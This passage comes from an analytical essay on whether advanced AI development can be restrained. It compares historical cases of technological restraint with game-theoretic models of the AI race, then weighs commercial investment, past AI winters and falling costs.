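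It is unclear how much anyone could have profited by behaving differently. Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions by releasing their vaccines two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand was not changing that quickly, and he has similar doubts about the other two cases. Nuclear power's health benefits, for instance, would have gone to the general public, and a utility can't charge people for them. He calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and says he can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. Whether a company can charge for the benefits matters for the comparison with AI, because a company that builds an AI system can charge people to use it.

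### Maas's survey

Heninger chose his cases because restraint had occurred in them, so they can't show how often it occurs. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, describes a broader survey of about 160 candidate cases. It sorts the cases by whether an actor chose restraint alone, several actors agreed on it, or outsiders imposed it. Maas also rates each case for how strong the restraint was and how well it would carry over to AGI, and acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

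*Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas's essay for the legal website Verfassungsblog, gives some examples. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee canceled OGAS, an early plan for something like the internet. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

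Not all of these cases count as restraint. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it, and nuclear-powered aircraft were costly as well as dangerous. A success rate also can't be calculated from the survey, because nobody has a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to restrain. Maas argues that the count is probably too low, since unbuilt technologies leave few records and people tend to assume in hindsight that abandoned ones could never have worked. That is a fair point, but some really could not have worked, and it is often impossible to tell which from the records. The survey does establish that projects which looked important at the time have stopped for many reasons, including treaties, public pressure and bureaucratic infighting.

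### Cloning, gene splicing and germ weapons

Governments rushed to ban human cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, as the Stanford law professor Hank Greely recalls in STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. It's curious no one has tried* (2020). A 2007 report from the UN University called reproductive cloning inevitable (BioEdge covered it under the headline *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*), but nearly thirty years after Dolly there is no confirmed cloned person. Several people, including the physicist Richard Seed, said they would produce one, but none has shown that they did. The law explains only part of this, since about 46 countries, fewer than a quarter of the total, have a formal ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, and the United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding. Lack of demand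 may explain more. Greely told Live Science that he saw no good reason to make human clones.

The restraint on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, was much shorter. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend a large class of experiments. They did so for about seven months, until scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 worked out how to resume safely. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia recounts, and for a time prohibited some especially dangerous experiments. The known cheating was minor. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a piece of bacterial DNA that the Institutes had not yet certified. But the moratorium was easy to keep, because the scientists who had to stop had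 largely proposed it themselves and expected to start again soon.

Biological weapons are the main case of serious cheating on a ban. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and production, came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, signed it and then secretly expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that appeared to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. The violation lasted some seventeen years and brought no obvious military advantage, partly because a secret weapon can't deter anyone. A secret AI program might be more useful to its owner, who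 could use the results in research or cyberattacks without announcing them.

### Substitutes and quick advantages

Barnett and colleagues answer most of this by arguing that a society can easily constrain a technology when an alternative works nearly as well and costs nearly as little. Countries without nuclear power, for example, burn coal or gas. They accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but point out that a country that cloned its most talented citizens would wait decades for any advantage. They say nuclear weapons, which have no conventional equivalent, are the proper test of their claim that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

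The cases fit this reply fairly well. Ordinary vaccine trials could replace challenge trials, though they were slightly slower. Recombinant DNA offered quick rewards, and biologists soon went back to it. Geoengineering fits less well, because nothing else would cool the planet as quickly or cheaply. But a country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too, so it would gain little advantage over them. In none of these cases did people give up a technology that would have quickly made its owner much stronger than everyone else.

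The history of nuclear weapons gives less support than Barnett and colleagues suggest to the claim that states never hold back from a technology that offers overwhelming military power. If that claim were true, there should be many more than today's nine nuclear states. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered ended without a lasting arsenal, as Maas points out, although some of these were never much more than a study. Sweden worked toward a bomb and stopped. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory in the 1990s. Japan and Germany could probably have built bombs decades ago and have not done so.

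Barnett and colleagues could answer that many of these countries had American protection as a substitute. This is convincing for Japan and Germany, but much less so for South Africa or Ukraine. They could also say that restraint came too late to matter, because the bomb already existed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. After the war the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. One lesson researchers have drawn from this failure, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

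Restraint failed to prevent the first nuclear bomb but did rather well at limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons. A similar record for advanced AI would help a great deal if the risk grows with the number of owners, but not if one system in one country is enough for a catastrophe.

Barnett and colleagues also cite censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on encryption, all of which failed. In each case the authorities were trying to stop the spread of a technology that already existed and could be smuggled or copied. These examples are a good reason to expect that advanced AI would spread once someone had built it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a coalition could prevent it from being built. The evidence on that question comes largely from the atomic bomb, which was built during a world war.

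The argument about substitutes also connects the claim that advanced AI is inevitable with the claim that it is necessary. If narrow AI can do most of what people want from advanced AI in energy, climate and space, then it is a substitute for those purposes, and by the reasoning of Barnett and colleagues, advanced AI should be easier to forgo. They would presumably say that nothing can substitute for the automation of all work, and they may be right about that.

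### How AI compares

The table scores AI on six conditions that seem to have mattered in these cases. The scores are judgments, and some could change.

| Condition | In the earlier cases | For AI | Helps restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible facilities | Nobody can hide the construction of a power plant | Data centers are visible, but what runs inside them is not | Partly |
| Few suppliers | Only ten states could cool the planet quickly | Very few companies can make the most advanced chips | Yes |
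| Scientific taboo | Geoengineering before 2006; human cloning | Large field, with many careers already invested | No |
| Capturable profit | Most benefits went to people who would not have paid | Companies can charge for use | No |
| Military value | Low for cloning and challenge trials, high for the bomb | High | No |
| Tolerance for a single failure | One extra power plant adds a little risk | One system might endanger everyone | Perhaps not |

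Korzekwa points out that an inspector can recognize a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data center training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine. He also notes that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built. Two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one, so Italy's refusal to build them reduces the total even if France builds its own. If a single AI system could do global harm, holding AI back only as much as nuclear power would not be enough.

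Maas adds that past projects were easier to abandon when their benefits were distant and uncertain and developers had nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they build the next.

These conditions restrain technologies in different ways, so simply counting the rows would be misleading. Taboos, low profits and low military value reduce the number of people who want a technology, while visible facilities and few suppliers make it possible to stop people who want it anyway. AI meets few of the first group of conditions and more of the second, so restraint on AI would have to rely on enforcement far more than restraint on cloning or geoengineering did. Chips are the obvious place to start enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments can monitor them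 largely because their manufacture is so complex and centralized. It also argues that norms could help, since most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed.

### Delay and renunciation

Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay or regulate a powerful technology, and deny only that they can forgo it forever. The cases here can't disprove that, because none has lasted long enough. The hold on recombinant DNA lasted seven months. The taboo on geoengineering papers lasted about three decades, counting from the first proposals in 1974, and the gap in American reactor construction lasted 35 years. People have held back human cloning for almost thirty years, but scientists have known how to clone a human embryo only since 2013. There is therefore some precedent for holding back AI for a generation, but almost none for doing so for a thousand years.

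A society can have good reason to delay a dangerous technology even if it fully expects to adopt it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about such a technology both by using it and by waiting, and that can't undo the steps it takes. Holding back today preserves the option of halting later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

The option to decide later has value only if people learn something during the delay and can still stop at the end of it. Neither is guaranteed. Opponents of geoengineering prevented the experiments that might have settled whether it was safe, so restraint delayed the learning too. The ability to stop can also disappear. To preserve it, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and track where new chips go. Enforcement would become much harder if developers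 could train a dangerous model with only a few chips, or with many chips scattered in small clusters. If a delay restricted AI companies but let chips spread untracked, governments could be less able to stop AI at the end of it than at the start.

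## Game theory of the AI race

Barnett and colleagues claim that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. This is a claim about incentives. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out under what assumptions such a claim follows.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange with the heads of two AI companies at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. One question to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said that he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men would apparently like everyone to slow down, yet both kept going. Two standard games can produce this result, and they call for different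 remedies.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Two mathematicians at the research organization RAND devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also from RAND, replaces the suspects with two countries.

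Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first country to build it receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a payoff *B*, which is normally smaller. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country is first with a probability *x* of less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall, because an AGI built in a hurry endangers everyone.

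Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is one quarter and the shared cost is 1. If both countries are cautious, each can expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. If only one accelerates, it can expect ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 − 1 = 7, and the other can expect 3. If both accelerate, each can expect 6 − 1 = 5. Each cell below lists country 1's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma (shared cost 1) | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
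|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever country 2 does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if country 2 doesn't accelerate, and 5 instead of 3 if country 2 does. The same is true for country 2. Mutual acceleration is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither country would gain by changing its own choice alone. Yet both countries would prefer that neither accelerate, because each would then get 6 instead of 5.

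Now raise the shared cost to 4 and leave everything else as it was.

| Trust game (shared cost 4) | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country whose rival is cautious now does better by being cautious too, because it gets 6 instead of 4. Mutual caution is now an equilibrium, and mutual acceleration still is too. Game theorists call this a trust game or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone, (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is larger than the shared cost, and in a trust game if it is smaller. In this example the gain is 2.

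In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by cheating even when it is certain that the other will comply, so a treaty needs penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs. In a trust game, good evidence that the other side is complying is enough. Racing can also be an equilibrium in a trust game without being inevitable, because the countries can change course together. Similarly, no Swedish driver could safely switch from the left side of the road to the right alone, but the whole country switched together one morning in September 1967.

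Taken at face value, Hassabis's answer describes a trust game, because in a prisoner's dilemma he would want to race even if he knew that everyone else had paused. But the answer is only weak evidence that the AI race is one, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also want rivals to believe that he would pause.

### How much danger it takes

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust game. They start from the assumptions that usually motivate the race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much danger is needed. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the cost of doom and *q* the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens,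 and both get zero. A side whose rival has paused can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* from building alone, so it prefers to pause as well if

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The boundary is a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good. The formula doesn't include how bad losing the race would be, because neither side loses if both stay out.

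The more a country fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival before choosing caution. In the trust game above, caution is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be cautious. If the payoff for being outrun were −4 instead of 0, it would need to be more than 75% sure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, called any arms control equilibrium around superintelligence "extremely unstable" because breaking out of it would be too easy. He may be right, but in a trust game better verification would reduce this problem.

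The formula's result also depends on whether humanity needs advanced AI. If the harm from going without superintelligence were as large as the value of winning, the boundary in the nine-to-one case would rise from 10% to 20%. One reader of the essay objected that a leader who hoped superintelligence would save them from dying of old age might value winning very highly. That would also raise the boundary.

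Even in a prisoner's dilemma, players who meet repeatedly can cooperate, because each can punish cheating later. AGI weakens this threat, since its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore also study a version in which the countries choose again every round and AGI arrives with some probability each time. When that probability is low, caution can last as long as two cautious countries earn more in the meantime than two hasty ones. This condition may not hold for AI, because each better model brings in revenue, although two hasty countries might also waste a lot of money on rival data centers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents another RAND model, likewise suggests that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

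### A race that somebody always wins

An older, much-cited model leaves out the option of stopping altogether. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners on safety does.

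Take two teams with full enmity and μ = 1.5. How safe they are depends on what they know.

In the *no-information* case, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the chance of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), which is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%.

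With private information, each team knows only its own capability, *c*. In equilibrium, it sets its safety at *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), here *c*/2, and the more capable team wins. The two teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.5, so the higher one averages 1. The winner's safety therefore averages 0.5, and the risk is 50%.

With *public information*, every team knows every other team's capability. The leading team is only as safe as its lead allows, because if it were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Its safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead is 0.5, and the maximum lowers average safety slightly, to 0.48, so the risk is about 52%.

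The same formulas give the other columns of this table, all with μ = 1.5.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

In this model, the race is much safer when there are fewer teams, less enmity between them and, more surprisingly, less information. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 had almost no information, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Companies now publish test scores for the models they release, which is closer to public information.

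Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team in their model builds AI and that one of them always wins. They can therefore use the model to estimate how careful the winner will be, but not to test whether AI is inevitable.

### When a pause serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses creates no such risk but is more likely to lose. The harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. It is measured relative to the value of winning safely, so *C* = 5 means that losing control would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good.

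They find four "strategic worlds":

- **Preemption.** Both states race, whatever they think of the result.
- **Trust.** Each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both states find it rational to pause.
- **Subversion.** The state in the lead pauses, and the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability usually decide the race, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues put the boundary between Preemption and Trust at a *C* of about 1.6, and the boundary between Trust and Safe Harmony at about 8.9. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, these boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If one state's lead is large enough that it would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, the result is Subversion for any *C* between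 about 1.4 and 3.6.

Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would presumably put *C* well above 1.6, and many would put it above 8.9. But in these formulas, one of the states still gets superintelligence after both pause, and it is perfectly safe. The result therefore supports a delay that solves the safety problem completely. It doesn't show that states would agree to give up superintelligence permanently or accept a long delay that might not make it safe.

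### Racing and pacing at different levels of risk

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

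The simplest case is a hazard rate that is the same at every level above safety. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, two cutoffs divide the possibilities:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between 0.5 and (1 − *g*)α = 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing instead of keeping to the speed of safety research. If the hazard is below this cutoff, each firm prefers a mutual race to mutual pacing, so neither is trapped. The public might well disagree, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits when they weigh the end of the world. Firms that also cared about other people's losses would be more willing to pace.

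Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a trust game. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but a profit-maximizing firm would still race. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does.

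Pacing also depends on how far AI is ahead of safety research when the firms start. If the gap is already large, the lost growth and continued danger while safety catches up outweigh the benefit of waiting, so the leader keeps racing even at a hazard rate that would have sustained pacing earlier. Delaying an agreement too long could therefore make it impossible.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see each advance late. If the delay is *L*, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. At intermediate hazard rates, firms can sustain pacing only if *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as METR's, inside the companies could shorten the delay.

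This result applies to a different situation from the one studied by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what they see afterward, so they only learn from information how close the race is. When firms can respond, each can slow down knowing that the other will see it and may do the same.

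However, Fudenberg and Koh find in *Racing to Ruin* that if a firm that stops can't start again, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for its rival to stop first. And if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational.

### What one lab can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly estimates the difference between racing and agreeing. In the model, three labs compete through a takeoff, defined as the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

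When the labs race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' combined payoff, each would spend 0.06%, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the probability would fall to 6%. The extra time lowers the risk because safety research continues. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the probability would fall only to 47%.

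Some of these figures are assumptions, not results. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland and colleagues' forecasts. Gan set the strength of the commercial contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50%. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and uses the model to estimate how much a rule would change it. If the probability of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it substantially, to about 4%.

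When only one lab holds back, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 27% as much as it does under the common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A lab that delays alone improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize, while a delay that applies to every lab leaves the odds unchanged. For the same reason, a safety pledge that sets no limit on speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, does not slow the labs in this model.

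This supports both the usual argument inside AI companies that stopping alone would change little, though a fall of 18 percentage points is not negligible, and the case for stopping or slowing together. But no lab in Gan's model can set its research to zero, so all of them finish the takeoff unless a catastrophe comes first. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan can tell us something about how dangerous the race is, but not whether anyone could call it off.

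### When the rival will not wait

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much bleaker conclusion, that a catastrophe which everyone would share does not deter anyone from racing, however large it is. Two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost *I* and, with probability π, wins a prize *V*. Otherwise a disaster costs each player *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

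Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Let the prize be 50, the disaster cost 100, the investment 1, and the chance of success one half. The leader can expect to lose 26 and the follower 50, so leading is better. If the disaster cost doubles to 200, the leader can expect to lose 76 and the follower 100. Leading is better by 24 in both cases, because the expected cost of disaster is the same for the leader and the follower and cancels.

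Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In this example it runs from 2 to 102, and doubling the disaster cost raises its upper end to 202. If each player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, a larger potential disaster gives it a stronger reason to go first, and the players who worry most may deploy earliest.

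The algebra is correct, and the same cancellation occurs in the payoff tables of the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. In the right-hand column, where country 2 accelerates, country 1 gains 2 by accelerating too, whether the shared cost is 1 or 4. The shared cost matters only in the left-hand column, where country 2 is cautious. Tan leaves that column out because he assumes that the rival accelerates. This assumption is why he differs from Abraham and colleagues. He defends it by saying that they describe the choice before a race begins, while his model describes a race already under way. If neither player deployed in the example, each would presumably get about zero instead of losing 26.

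Tan also assumes that waiting does not make the disaster less likely, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it does. A state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and there is no catastrophe if it wins. A unilateral pause therefore cuts the overall risk from 15% to about 12%, which is worth doing if *C* is high enough.

Tan's assumption is plausible for the last days before a deployment, if neither side could see in time that the other had held back. It is less plausible for the preceding years of development, when companies watch one another's releases and a large data center is hard to hide. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would let a player wait while its rival was still far from deploying, but expects a dash at the end when one of them gets close. One remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. With the first set of numbers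 above, a share of slightly less than half would remove the reason to deploy too early. That would be a lot to ask of a winner, and it is disputed whether winning would bring lasting dominance.

### Assumed numbers and perceived risks

These models show that racing is an equilibrium under the conditions they assume. It is the only equilibrium if the shared danger is small compared with the gain from going first, or if the rival is sure to race. In much of the remaining range of conditions, restraint is also an equilibrium. To call the race inevitable on these grounds, someone would have to show that racing is the only equilibrium under actual conditions.

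The models can't show that, because the important numbers are assumptions. Nobody has measured the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, or how many times worse that would be than coming second. A fairly small change in an assumed number can also change which game the players are in. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues, raising the shared cost from 1.9 to 2.1 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

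The models also simplify the players. They treat each state as a single decision-maker, but Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every four years and may prefer a policy that brings results sooner. Most of the models have two players and Gan's baseline has three, so they leave out any newcomer who never joined the agreement. Adding players usually makes the outcome worse. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four.

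Finally, countries act on the risk they perceive, so one country that underestimates it can start a race that leaves both worse off. Suppose the shared cost is really 4 but country 2 believes it is 1. Country 2 thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates whatever country 1 does. Country 1 knows the real cost, but against a rival that is certain to accelerate, it gets 2 by accelerating and 0 by holding back, so it accelerates too.

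Conversely, evidence that convinced both countries of the danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game without any change in the technology. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving that way, and cite open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are reasonable signs of growing concern. But the 61% of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos in 2023 that AI threatens humanity's future do not decide how fast to build it, and those who do have more to gain from going first.

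## How strong the commercial and national pressures are

Models of the AI race assume that the prize is worth racing for and that a rival is close behind. Nobody can measure what superintelligence would be worth, but companies disclose how much they invest in AI, and researchers can estimate how closely rivals follow one another and how many chips each country makes.

### Three trillion dollars of commitments

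By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centers, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier, and Meta's is over $800 billion. The total is hard to interpret because it mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, and some of the money is not for data centers.

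Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, which comes to about $740 billion. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a similar total of $745 billion in July. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

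Economists advise companies to ignore money they can't get back, and a company that follows this advice will often keep running a project that loses money overall. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and earns $2 billion a year for five years. It loses $5 billion overall, so nobody who foresaw this would build it. But once it is built, the owner is $1 billion a year better off running it than closing it. Long leases have a similar effect, because the tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the building. Leases that have yet to begin make up $1.3 trillion of the commitments.

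This gives companies a reason to use their data centers, which is different from a reason to build AGI. The owner in the example could earn its $2 billion by selling access to an existing model, so a rule that banned training stronger models but allowed companies to sell current ones would protect much of the investment. One company could hardly follow such a rule alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best free models able to run on a home computer were a year or less behind the leading ones. A company that stopped improving its model would soon be competing with free models that were just as good.

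The spending has also made companies more dependent on investors. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their businesses bring in. They have to cover the difference from savings or with money from investors. Stanciuc mentions a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off. If investors agreed, Alphabet and Meta could cut back and rely on advertising revenue, while AI companies with no other business would have to shrink.

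Cheap competitors could bring this about. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a fear that models will become interchangeable goods with thin profit margins, which would be disastrous for the leading laboratories. For now, Anthropic's sales seem to cover its computing bill, though it also has salaries and other costs to pay. Cloutier and colleagues put its revenue at more than $65 billion a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year.

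### The AI winters

AI has lost funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's science funding council that the field had delivered little of what it promised, and Britain ended support for AI at most of its universities. DARPA, the US defense research agency, cut its own AI funding around the same time. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists. The US government also spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says the program failed even by its own standards. In 1987 the market for specialized AI computers collapsed, and government funding soon fell again.

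Researchers call these periods AI winters. They are the clearest cases of AI development slowing in several countries at once, and they happened without a negotiated agreement. But each lasted a decade at most, and the research never stopped entirely. A few academics kept improving neural networks on ordinary university computers, and today's models are based on that work.

A loss of funding would slow the most advanced AI work more today than it did in the 1970s and 1980s, because nobody can train a leading model on an ordinary university computer. Funders left then because the products disappointed them, which is less likely now that models prove famous theorems and earn tens of billions of dollars. The telecommunications crash of 2001 may be a better guide to what would follow overspending on a product that works. Companies that had laid too much fiber-optic cable went bankrupt, and others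 bought the cable cheaply and used it. AI chips go out of date much faster than cable, so buyers would have less time to use them. A crash could plausibly delay advanced AI by some years, but governments could not count on one happening when they needed it.

### Why falling costs favor a delay over a ban

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

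Buyers have not seen their bills fall like this. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) calculated that the quality-adjusted price of AI services roughly halved in a year, and that the price per completed task stopped falling. Newer models reason at length before they answer, so they use more computing per task. These findings are compatible with Roodman and Bye's because most buyers keep moving to better models instead of buying last year's performance at this year's price. Roodman and Bye's measure is more relevant to a ban, which would forbid a fixed level of capability.

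Their figure is for running a model, but the cost of training one matters most for a ban on development. That cost also falls as chips and methods improve. If training a dangerous model cost $10 billion today and the cost fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about $41 million after five years, which thousands of companies could afford, and about $170,000 after ten. Even if the cost only halved each year, it would be about $10 million after ten years. A permanent ban would therefore eventually have to restrain small companies and perhaps individuals, as well as the few very large organizations that a five-year delay has to restrain.

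The investment is partly responsible for the fall in cost, though, so an agreement that also restricted work on better chips and training methods would slow it. Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only about fivefold a year two years later. A ban might therefore last longer than would be expected from a simple extrapolation, but it would have to restrict much more research.

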